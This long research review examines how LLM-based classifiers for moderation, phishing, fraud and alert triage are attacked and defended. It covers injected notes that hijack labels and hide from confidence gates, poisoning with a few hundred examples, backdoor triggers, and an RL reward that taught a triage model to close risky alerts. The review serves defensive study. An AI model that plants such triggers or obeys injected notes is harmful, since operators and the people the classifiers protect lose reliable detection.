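Several features of the experiment probably make the danger look greater than it is. The posts had already got past one moderation system, and the rewriting model received the moderator's written reasons as well as its verdict, which few platforms would reveal in such detail. Success also depended heavily on the rewriting model. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main rewriting model succeeded 73.0% of the time, a smaller open model 39.9%, and GPT-5.5 12.3%, mostly because GPT-5.5 refused or wrote harmless versions. However, human reviewers recognised harmful meaning in many rewrites that the automatic check had rejected, so Jian and colleagues treat their success rate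 as a lower bound.

A platform could flag more posts to catch the rewrites, but the study contains no harmless posts, so it can't show how many innocent users that would affect.

### Getting legitimate users flagged

An attacker may also want harmless items flagged, to silence a rival or to keep reviewers busy. Hu and colleagues list keeping reviewers busy as a separate goal in their study of Jev. The attacker lowers the model's confidence without changing its correct answer, so that the service sends the case to a human reviewer.

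Li and colleagues added a sentence to harmless chatbot requests saying that the wording might sound alarming but was legitimate. The share of these requests that the GLM models stopped rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. The decisions of Jev and the two OpenAI models changed no more than they did when the models received the same request twice. Honest users who add such a sentence to prevent a misunderstanding may therefore make one more likely.

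To harm somebody else in this way, an attacker needs to get text into that person's item. This is easier when a platform sends the model a whole conversation, because anyone who can reply can then write part of the input. A model that gives the whole thread one label could flag the original author for a stranger's words.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) studied a more technical version, in which adversarial text or poisoned training data makes a chatbot's safety filter reject a legitimate user's requests. According to the paper, the user could remove the threat by inspecting the software and its configuration files. The attacker would therefore need access to the victim's software first, so the attack is less practical than replying to a post.

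### Web pages written to deceive two readers

A phishing page has to convince a person that it is real while getting a detector to classify it as harmless. The attacker can address the model in text that the victim never sees, as in the scam advertisement that Unit 42 found.

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands and inserted 25 different messages at eight places in the code, producing 2,000 pages. They gave four models each page's code, screenshot and address. Without the messages, all four models had classified every page as phishing. The researchers counted any result other than "phishing" as a successful attack, including refusals and answers that a program could not read.

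They also tested a defence that marks page content as untrusted, checks the answer's format and looks up the brand's real web addresses. The table gives the attack's success rate on the imitation pages and on 25 real phishing sites to which the researchers added similar messages. The last column gives false alarms on 250 ordinary websites.

| Model | Imitation pages, basic prompt | Imitation pages, defence | Real sites, basic prompt | Real sites, defence | False alarms, basic prompt and defence |
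|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 8.9% | 1.6%, 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 25.8% | 5.2%, 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 48.0% | 2.0%, 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 20.4% | 6.5%, 25.2% |

With GPT-5, a defence that had almost eliminated the problem on imitation pages let through about one attack in eleven on real sites, so tests on imitation pages can overstate how well a defence works. Gemma 3's improvement came with false alarms on a quarter of ordinary sites. All four models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

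The most effective messages presented the page as legitimate, for example as material for education or security training. With the basic prompt, they succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. Llama Guard 3 failed on a similar claim in the tests by Li and colleagues. The claim is plausible because some companies send their staff fake phishing emails as training, but a mail filter can check it against the company's schedule of exercises.

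The lookup of brand addresses uses the same kind of evidence, because an attacker can write anything on the page but can't make it appear at the bank's real address. However, the lookup works only for brands on its list, which needs constant updating.

### Fraud models that read numbers and fraud models that read text

Most of a bank's data on a payment is numbers and categories, such as the amount, time, device and account age. Conventional fraud models calculate a score from this data and don't process free text, so prompt injection doesn't work on them. Criminals instead evade them by changing their behaviour, for instance by splitting a large transfer into small ones.

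In fraud detection, language models add risk where they read payment notes, insurance claims, support chats or scammers' messages to victims. The amount of risk depends on how the firm combines the language model with the model that analyzes numerical data. A false note can help a thief only if the language model's output can lower the level of suspicion set by the numerical model.

Most public tests concern the scam messages themselves. In *Scam Shield*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite scams in a neutral, professional tone, without urgency or unusual payment demands. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 messages, including such rewrites. The fine-tuned model detected rewritten scams better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, two commercial models that were already old when the study appeared.

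To save time, the complete system runs four conventional classifiers first and uses the Llama model only if they disagree. If all four give a rewrite the same wrong label, it never reaches the Llama model, which was trained to recognise such rewrites.

*Talking Like a Phisher* (2025) used GPT-4o to reword transcripts of phone scams, and the reworded transcripts evaded classifiers trained on Korean calls. Those classifiers relied on word statistics, so adding harmless sentences was enough to shift the result. The study shows how language models help scammers, but not how well the models detect scams. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) cites work in which small edits to scam messages caused large drops in language models' accuracy. It also cites a study of phone scams that found low recall and biased data.

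Insurers' models read longer documents. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on past warranty claims, whose recommendations closely matched earlier practice. This is only partly good for fraud detection, because insurers have paid some false claims without noticing, and the model may repeat those mistakes.

*InsClaimBench* (2026) tested language models on 3,780 car, property and health insurance cases, each split into separate rule judgments. The models were not consistently reliable, and they often reached the wrong final decision despite doing well on single judgments. Cases average about 23 judgments. If a model got each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 23 right in only 63% of cases. Clear rules are therefore not enough to make a task safe when a decision depends on many of them, and a dishonest claimant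 may need to change only one of the model's judgments.

There is very little public evidence on attackers manipulating payment notes, claims or support chats. Hu and colleagues mention that an attacker could write a note attached to an insurance claim, but their main results combine many kinds of question. Published tests of scam detectors use messages outside any payment system, so they don't show whether a changed label would have released money. Banks and insurers could measure this with their own confirmed fraud cases, but they have little reason to publish which wording worked, since criminals could use it.

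## What can poisoned training data do to a classifier?

Poisoned training data can make a classifier less accurate overall, more likely to close alerts, or unable to detect one kind of item while it handles everything else normally. Poisoning changes the model, so the effect lasts until the operator retrains or replaces it, whereas a prompt injection or a cover story affects only the item that contains it.

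### How outside text becomes training data

Few outsiders can edit a company's training set, but companies often build these sets from material that outsiders helped create. A platform that trains its moderation model on user reports lets anyone with an account propose a label, as does a mail provider that trains its spam filter on clicks of its "not spam" button.

In a security operations center, the labels usually come from analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, that imitates analysts' actions to close benign alerts automatically. *REFINE* (2026) adapts a triage agent to a company's own record of escalated and dismissed alerts, and assumes that nobody has manipulated the alerts or the labels. This is a strong assumption even if every analyst is honest, because outsiders write some of the text in the alerts.

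Companies share threat data, such as lists of malicious files and addresses, but the recipient usually can't check the labels. Many developers also have a stronger model label their training examples because it is cheaper than paying people. If a prompt injection changes one of that model's labels, the new classifier learns the attacker's label as correct.

An operator can also introduce a backdoor by downloading poisoned data or model weights. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) identifies shared adapters, which are small sets of add-on weights, and datasets assembled from third-party web pages as sources of this risk. A malicious adapter can keep its backdoor even after being merged with a harmless one. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists attacks on a model's weights before release, including one in which the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes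 the model, so testing the model when it is downloaded would not find it.

### How a wrong closure becomes a "harmless" example

Suppose a SOC retrains its classifier every month and labels every closed alert "harmless". In January the model wrongly closes an alert from a real intrusion, and nobody reads it. In February that alert is in the training set as "harmless", and training makes the model more confident in that label. The new model closes similar alerts more readily, and those alerts go into the March training set.

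Whether the error grows depends on how often the pipeline catches similar attacks. For alerts the model can't tell apart, training loss is lowest when the predicted probability of malice matches the share labeled malicious. If the pipeline caught 15 of 20 similar attacks, the model learns that such alerts are malicious about 75% of the time and keeps them open. If the pipeline closed all 20, nothing in the record shows that such alerts can be malicious. The loop therefore does the most harm with attacks that the pipeline always misses. If a SOC closed every lowest-severity alert unread and trained on the result, its model would learn that the 54 or so real incidents a year in Intezer's example were harmless.

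The same loop can exist without retraining. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes systems in which confirmed false positives lead to new suppression rules or changed detection thresholds. According to the survey, the field still lacks an auditable way to make such changes without causing gradual drift or attacker-controlled blind spots. A suppressed alert may never reach the classifier.

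An attacker could also exploit retraining when analysts label every alert correctly. If someone repeatedly triggers harmless alerts that share an unusual feature, analysts will rightly dismiss them, and a model retrained on those decisions may learn to associate the feature with harmless activity. In fraud detection, wrong labels can enter the training data without an attacker, because a bank that retrains on last week's payments labels fraud as honest if customers haven't yet disputed it.

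### Degradation, a shifted threshold and a backdoor

When some attacks in the training data are labeled harmless and some harmless items are labeled attacks, the model misses more attacks and flags more harmless items. An operator can detect this with an ordinary test if the test labels are right. If the test set comes from the same record as the training set, it contains the same mistakes, and the model's answers are scored as correct when they repeat them.

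Labels that are wrong in only one direction have the same effect as a change of threshold. Suppose a random share ε of the real attacks in the training data is mislabeled "benign", and all benign alerts are labeled correctly. For an alert whose true attack probability is p, a well-trained model will then estimate p(1 − ε). A rule that closes alerts when this estimate is below 0.03 now closes those with p < 0.03/(1 − ε). If half the attacks are mislabeled, the cut-off is 0.06, so the operator's setting of 0.97 for "benign" has the effect of 0.94.

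A backdoor affects only items that contain a trigger, a feature chosen by the attacker, such as a word, a user name or a style of writing. The attacker's examples pair the trigger with the wrong label, while the other examples keep their correct labels. The model can fit both groups by making an exception for the trigger and handling other items as before. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise distinguishes flipped labels, which reduce overall performance, from backdoors, which preserve accuracy on clean data.

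This invented example shows how little a backdoor can change a classifier's results on an ordinary test. Of 10,000 alerts, 100 are attacks, and 5 of those attacks contain the trigger. The clean model finds 90 attacks, including these 5, and wrongly flags 99 harmless alerts. The backdoored model gives the same results except that it misses the 5 attacks with the trigger, so it finds 85.

| Measure | Clean model | Backdoored model |
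|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.91% | 98.86% |
| Recall on all attacks | 90% | 85% |
| Recall on attacks with the trigger | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, about half its standard error in a sample of this size. Recall falls by five points, but with 100 attacks it can easily vary by six points between test sets. A random test set of 1,000 alerts would have only a 39% chance of containing the trigger. If the attacker hasn't used the trigger yet, no past alert contains it, and both models get identical scores.

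### How many poisoned examples does an attacker need?

Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) that about 100 poisoned examples could be enough to make a model misclassify texts containing a trigger. They fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets, half about sentiment and half about toxic language, and put poisoned examples into five of them. They then tested the models on 13 other classification tasks, including hate speech and personal attack detection. With 100 wrongly labelled examples, the main model classified 92.8% of negative texts that contained the trigger as positive or harmless, while its accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

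Poisoned examples also worked when they were correctly labelled, though less well, and checking every label would not have caught them. One hundred of them produced errors in 55.6% of cases, and 400 produced errors in 77.6%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had long described the strength of poisoning attacks by that percentage, which suggests that a large training set offers some protection. The team trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor that made the model write gibberish, while 100 did not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

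Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments, which are closer to what a SOC might do. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German when a trigger was present, on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. They fitted a curve in which the number needed grows with log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, log log n rises only from 1.9 to 2.4. They warn that other curves could fit the same data.

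The number varies with how the model is trained, however. With 1,000 examples, it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. The order of the data also mattered. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on clean examples afterward removed most of the effect.

Souly and colleagues tested backdoors that made models write gibberish, switch languages or answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Unlike Wan and colleagues, they did not test classification. A classifier might need fewer poisoned examples because a label is a simpler output, but this is a guess.

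### Backdoors in security and safety classifiers

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested data poisoning in alert triage by fine-tuning two small open models on 1,000 synthetic alerts about suspicious programs. For the poisoned versions, they added 100 malicious alerts from one user, all labelled benign.

| Model | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3 4B | That user's attacks missed, Llama | That user's attacks missed, Qwen |
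|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen interpret the last row as a perfect backdoor in a model that still looks much better than the original. In their scenario, a security team adopts such a model because it beats the old one on a benchmark. If the team could compare it with a cleanly trained version, it would see that the poisoned model was less accurate, by 13 points for Llama and 3 for Qwen.

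The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the poisoning created no backdoor and just made the models label every alert benign. The untuned Qwen model scored 17.3% and labelled none of the user's attacks benign, while both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious, the untuned model labelled every alert malicious, and the poisoned models labelled every alert benign. The recall on other users' attacks would show whether this happened, but Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report it.

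Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *ToxScreen*. They built roughly 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. Some of these models are safety classifiers that label a request with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". The table gives the share of harmful requests that each classifier labelled safe with its strongest backdoor.

| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
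|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 14% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 96% |

Most of these models would look like usable classifiers in a test without the trigger. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoors either, since it stayed within about 2.5% of a clean model's. But scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10% in models with a different kind of backdoor, which changes the tone of an answer. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an unusual score on TruthfulQA can be a sign of tampering even when the average looks normal. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model resisted but the 70-billion-parameter version did not.

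Two of the results are less clear because random words also changed the label. In the Qwen classifier, 97% of randomly chosen words changed it to "safe", so the training had made the model fragile in general. In the OLMo classifier, 22 random words worked better than the planted one. Both models would be dangerous to use, but an operator could discover the problem by adding random words to known harmful items.

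*ToxScreen* poisoned 10% of the training set for most of its models, a far larger share than in the biggest datasets that Souly and colleagues used. Its classifiers judged requests to a chatbot, where the evidence is the request itself. No comparable study seems to exist for classifiers of alerts, phishing or payments.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to a poisoned batch can strengthen the poison's effect. In their main experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for requests that included a certain name. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had written for requests without the name, the share of German answers rose to 72% for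 prompts with the name and stayed at zero for prompts with other names.

They found the same pattern in a small image classifier for handwritten digits. The poisoned images showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The classifier also labelled 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7, although no images of those digits had been poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 spread the backdoor further to the other digits, raising that rate to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the rise. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch almost always worked with or without clean data.

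A possible reason is that clean data tells the model which feature to blame. In a poisoned batch, the trigger always appears together with the same kind of task, so the model can attribute the odd behaviour to either. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task and leave the trigger. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the learned backdoor is

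L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the poisoned behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The paper uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at about 3%.

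Training data for triage fits this description well, since most of it consists of correctly labelled alerts that resemble the poisoned ones. A team could train a small model on a suspicious batch alone, find no backdoor, and then create one by adding the batch to its main dataset. Souly and colleagues did not see clean data strengthen their backdoors, perhaps because their fine-tuning sets for harmful requests always included a matching clean example for each poisoned one.

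The number lists are also relevant to labels written by another model, because the lists carried a habit that no reader could see. But earlier work found that this kind of transfer requires both models to start from the same weights. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models, and they nearly always trained adapters. They did not test alert classifiers.

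### Bad training without an attacker

Training on data that nobody has tampered with can produce a blind spot much like one caused by poisoning. Canale fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to triage the simulated company's alerts. The training data left out ten attack types, and the test included 83 attack alerts of those types. After one pass through the training data, the model wrongly closed 36% of these alerts. Canale then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones.

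| Training | Attack alerts closed, familiar types | Attack alerts closed, unseen types | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through labelled examples | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |
| Two passes through labelled examples | 2% | 13% | 89% |

In all six runs, the model became worse on attacks but closed a larger share of false alarms, which is the measure a SOC would probably advertise. The runs involved no trigger, and nobody had tampered with the data.

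The rewards offer an explanation. The model gained 1 point for a correct verdict. Closing an attack cost 1 point, and calling a false alarm malicious cost half a point. Sending an alert to a person earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If p is the probability of an attack, the average rewards, leaving aside a smaller part for citing the right evidence, are:

| Answer | Average reward |
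|---|---|
| Close | (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p |
| Send to a person | 0.5p |
| Call malicious | p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5 |

Closing an alert has a higher expected reward than sending it to a person when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4, where p is the probability that the alert is an attack. Calling the alert malicious is best when p is above 0.5, so sending it to a person is best only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5. A model that maximized expected reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. In the earlier example, where a review cost $10 and an intrusion cost $100,000, closing made sense only when that chance was below 0.01%.

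Canale tested a larger penalty for closing attacks in two runs, with no clear improvement. The runs closed 43% and 70% of the unseen types, compared with 57% and 68% under the original penalty. With a penalty of k points, closing has the higher expected reward when p < 1/(k + 1.5), so a fivefold penalty lowers the limit from 0.4 to about 0.15. The training method, GRPO, may have cancelled much of this change. It generates several answers to the same alert, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the rewards. If the group contains only closures and reviews, a larger penalty increases the differences and the spread in the same proportion, so the adjusted values stay the same.

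Canale presents the incentive only as a hypothesis. The fine-tuned models stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so nobody could check which probabilities they had learned. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers gave the model anything to learn from, so each run rests on few updates. The result also depended on the starting point. In a single run, a version trained on all attack types closed 27% of attack alerts before reinforcement learning and 16% after it. When tuned models ran in the complete pipeline, reinforcement learning reduced the lost cases from 15 to 4 of the 25 that depended on the model. A second pass through the labelled examples reduced them to zero.

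The experiment shows that the reward can encode a bad closing rule and that training runs with the same data can differ widely, but not that reinforcement learning always harms triage. It also offers a way to tell accidental error from a backdoor. Canale's damage varied from run to run and affected many unseen attacks, while a backdoor should return each time someone trains on the same poisoned data and should depend on one feature.

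### Which defences help

Recording where each example came from takes little effort and makes the other defences possible. For every label, the record should show who or what assigned it, when, and whether a person read the item. An operator who discovers a bad source can then remove its examples and retrain. Because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a limit on any one outside source should be an absolute number. A limit of 1% per source would allow 1,000 examples from one source in a set of 100,000, more than ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

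This information should stay out of the text the model reads. Clarke and colleagues point out that a template or tag unique to one source can itself become a trigger, and they suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing the data. They haven't tested this.

The operator can break the feedback loop by giving "closed by the model" and "judged harmless by an analyst" different labels and training only on the second. Waiting before training also helps in fraud detection, where most disputes arrive within a few months. It helps less in triage, where an intrusion may go unnoticed for longer. Human review catches wrong labels but not the correctly labelled poison that Wan and colleagues used, and it takes up the time that the classifier was meant to save.

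Automatic screening finds some poisoned examples, but it can also discard clean data and lower accuracy. Wan and colleagues removed the examples on which a partly trained model made the largest errors. Dropping 6.3% of the data eliminated half of the poison and reduced the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 35.2%, but ordinary accuracy fell by 3 points. With a model that had trained for longer, eliminating half of the poison would have required dropping 53.2% of the data. Harmful data can also pass screening undetected, as it did with both a standard safety classifier and a general AI auditor in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026).

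Stopping training early is another partial defence, because models tend to learn the poison later than the main task. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, stopping after two passes through the training data instead of ten reduced the attack's success rate to 21.4%, but also lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Stopping early may also reduce recall, even if the data contains no backdoor. Canale's model missed far more attacks after one pass than after two.

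Further training on clean data can weaken an existing backdoor. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, training on 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour greatly reduced the backdoor's effect. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct and could use the trigger to measure the result. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the backdoor has gone. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), however, cites evidence that backdoors can survive safety training, and concludes that nobody yet knows how to remove them effectively from deployed models.

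Searching a finished model for triggers is no more reliable. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random words plus the planted trigger on each model and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. A real defender would have to guess a list that contains the trigger, and a trigger that is a phrase or a writing style may not be on any list.

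An operator can test directly for unintentional errors by leaving whole attack types, not just individual alerts, out of the training data and then measuring recall on them. Canale's results suggest repeating this over several training runs, since a single run could have shown 43% or 86%. The test won't reveal a backdoor unless the held-out attacks happen to contain the trigger.

An operator can compare a new model with the previous one on its own traffic, without needing correct labels. Both models label the same past alerts, and a person reads those that the old model kept open and the new one would close. A difference alone does not prove poisoning, because harmless retraining also changes labels. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) addresses this problem for models that write text. The method finds the tasks on which a fine-tuned model differs most from its base model,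 then searches the fine-tuned model's answers on those tasks for phrases that recur but never appear in the base model's answers. In tests on 216 poisoned models, detection improved with the strength of the attack, and clean models caused few false alarms.

A triage team could replay alerts through the previous and new models and look for a feature that the changed labels have in common, such as one user name or one supplier's software. This comparison misses a trigger that is absent from the replayed alerts, so it works best alongside seeded tests and audit samples from the live pipeline. It also fails if the previous model was trained on the same poisoned data. An operator who retrains every month should also compare each new version with an older model, trained before the pipeline began to learn from its own alert closures.

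## Do low confidence or a second model reveal a manipulated label?

Low confidence reveals some manipulated labels, but an attacker can hide most of the others by adding text that claims certainty. A second model helps only if the same text doesn't mislead it too.

### How a confidence gate works

A confidence gate sends an item to human review when the model's top probability is below a threshold. This could catch an attack if the text that pulls the model away from the evidence also leaves its probability split between two answers. A gate needs no attack examples or access to the model's weights, so an operator can add one to almost any pipeline that returns probabilities.

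To set the threshold, the operator runs the classifier on n clean inputs, which contain no injected text. Each answer gets a score of 1 − p_max, where p_max is the top probability. For example, an answer with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 scores 0.10. The operator also chooses α, the share of clean inputs that people have time to review. The operator then sorts the clean scores from smallest to largest and sets the threshold τ to the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. In operation, a person reviews every item that scores above τ.

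With 100 clean inputs and an α of 5%, the position is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so τ is the 96th smallest score. A new clean input's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 positions below, between and above the old scores. Five of those positions are above the 96th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/101, just under 5%. This rate is an average over many possible sets of 100 inputs, and it holds only while new clean inputs resemble the old ones. It does not measure how many hijacked labels the gate will catch.

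### A good ranking can hide a poor alarm

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of such gates in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*. They tested three general language models (GPT-6 Luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash) and two decision models (Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.14). The models sorted news articles into four topics and film reviews into positive and negative. In the main tests, the researchers added a plain note to each item, falsely stating that someone had already verified a particular wrong label.

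They first measured how well low confidence ranks hijacked answers above clean ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 15 different injected texts on news articles, AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93 for all five systems. But gates set for a 5% false alarm rate missed 36% to 73% of the labels that the plain note had hijacked on the three language models.

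An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 90 of 100 clean answers have a top probability of 0.99, the other 10 have 0.55, and every hijacked answer has 0.73. A hijacked answer is then less confident than a random clean one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. The gate scores each answer as one minus its top probability and sets its threshold at the 96th smallest clean score. That score belongs to one of the ten uncertain answers, so the threshold is 0.45. The hijacked answers score 0.27, so the gate catches none of them.

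In the real data, too, most clean answers were nearly certain, and the threshold fell among the few that weren't. In the first news run with GPT-6 Luna, the gate sent answers to review if their top probability was below 0.62, but the median for hijacked answers was 0.68. Of the 200 articles in this run, 189 were eligible, meaning the model had not already given them the attacker's label without the note. The note hijacked 114 of the 189. The gate flagged 38 of these and missed 76, so it missed 67% of the hijacked labels, and the attack succeeded unnoticed on 40% of all eligible articles.

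The 67% is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 34% to 95%, partly because the threshold depended on the few least confident of 100 clean articles. A second run used 500 clean articles to set the threshold and 400 others for the test, and the gate on the same model missed only 36%. The researchers then repeatedly set the threshold with 100 articles drawn from those 500 and kept the same test articles. The missed share ranged from 24% to 64%. A gate set with 100 items may therefore turn out much better or worse by chance, and collecting several hundred more clean items is an easy way to reduce this risk.

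Accepting more false alarms reduces the share of missed hijacks only gradually. At a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the gates still missed 22% to 45% of the hijacks caused by the plain note.

### Text that claims certainty

Yao and colleagues also tested adding a sentence to the note that called the attacker's label certain. An attacker can write this sentence without querying the model or knowing the threshold. The table shows the second news run.

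| System | Hijacked by the plain note | Missed by the gate | Hijacked by the note claiming certainty | Missed by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 250 of 383 | 36% | 383 of 383 | 95% |
| Kimi-K3 | 121 of 386 | 54% | 386 of 386 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 116 of 385 | 53% | 385 of 385 | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 2 of 384 | 2 of 2 | 288 of 384 | 77% |
| Jev 1.14 | 40 of 385 | 68% | 63 of 385 | 59% |

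On the language models, the added sentence made the attack succeed more often and hid nearly all of the successes from the gates. The gates missed 95% to 100% of successful attacks across both news runs and 98% to 100% on film reviews. With the false alarm target doubled to 10%, they still missed 86% to 100% on news. Gates that used the difference between the top two probabilities, or the spread of probability over all the labels, did no better.

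A stricter fixed threshold would also have missed many of these hijacked answers. In the first run, their median top probability was 0.99 on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, so more than half would have passed even the 0.97 rule in The Hacker News' triage example.

When news labels were sorted from least to most confident, hijacked labels tended to rank somewhat above clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.78. The AUROC was 0.78 in the first run with GPT-6 Luna, yet the gate missed 186 of 187 hijacked labels. A team could still use confidence scores to decide which labels to review first, but on film reviews the ranking was no better than chance for two of the three language models.

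### Why studies of confidence disagree

Hu and colleagues tested a gate that accepted Jev's answers only when their confidence was at least 0.8. They used questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. Under attack, 58.7% of the answers still passed the gate, and the other 41.3% went to a person. Of the answers that passed, 23.5% were wrong, so 13.8% of all attacked requests ended in a wrong automated action.

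The 13.8% is an average over twelve methods, including small edits that rarely change anything. Of the answers that passed the gate, 95.7% were wrong when the attack was a false administrator's notice, and 81.6% were wrong when it was a flawed argument. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced wrong automated actions to about 3% of attacked requests, but left only 37.7% of the answers automatic.

In *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) found even less benefit from confidence. They studied small open models that decide whether to allow or block a message or an agent's action, and measured confidence as the distance between the probability of "block" and 0.5. For 1,410 decisions that an attack reversed, this distance averaged 0.149 before the attack and 0.151 after it. A typical reversal would therefore move the probability of "block" from about 0.65 to 0.35,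 and a rule that flags probabilities near 0.5 would not detect it.

Under attack, these models allowed 60% of prohibited items. Sending the least certain 10% of items to review reduced that share to 54%. Reviewing 46% of all items reduced it to 25%, although reviewers could have caught every prohibited item with that much reviewing if they had known which items to read.

These models were much weaker than the ones Yao and colleagues tested. On three public datasets, their accuracy ranged from 36% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. When one of them correctly blocked an item, its median probability for "block" was only 0.57. A gate detects a hijack by the drop in confidence it causes, and these models' confidence was already too low to drop much. On the news task, clean answers were usually close to certain, so an ordinary hijack stood out more.

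Azizi and colleagues also found that attacks mostly reversed decisions whose scores had been close to 0.5 before the attack. This is of limited help to the operator, who sees only the item with the attacker's text already in it and can't tell how confident the model would have been without that text.

In the moderation test by Li and colleagues, by contrast, all seven requests that their strongest attack got past Jev received low-confidence labels, so a gate would have sent them to a person. But seven is a small sample. Even if a third of such escapes had high confidence, all seven would have low confidence about 6% of the time.

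The operator can't safely copy a confidence threshold from another system. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) compared decision models and general models that choose an agent's next step, and found that their calibration varied far more than their accuracy. One version of Gemma averaged 0.98 confidence but was right 79% of the time, while the decision model Kev-9B averaged 0.47 and was right 62% of the time. A threshold of 0.9 would accept almost everything from Gemma and send a large share of Kev-9B's answers to review. After tests on six datasets, *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) also recommends validating thresholds on each task instead of relying on a vendor's claim of good calibration.

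"Confidence" can mean different things. When Jev chooses between n options, it reports confidence as (n·p_max − 1)/(n − 1), where p_max is the probability of the most likely option. This is zero when all options are equally likely. A reported confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a top probability of 0.90 with two options but 0.85 with four. Adding an option therefore slightly lowers the top probability needed to pass a fixed confidence threshold.

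### Asking a second model

Another safeguard compares the labels from two models and sends the item to a person if they differ. This works when the models make mistakes on different items. A note injected into the item undermines this safeguard because both models read the same note.

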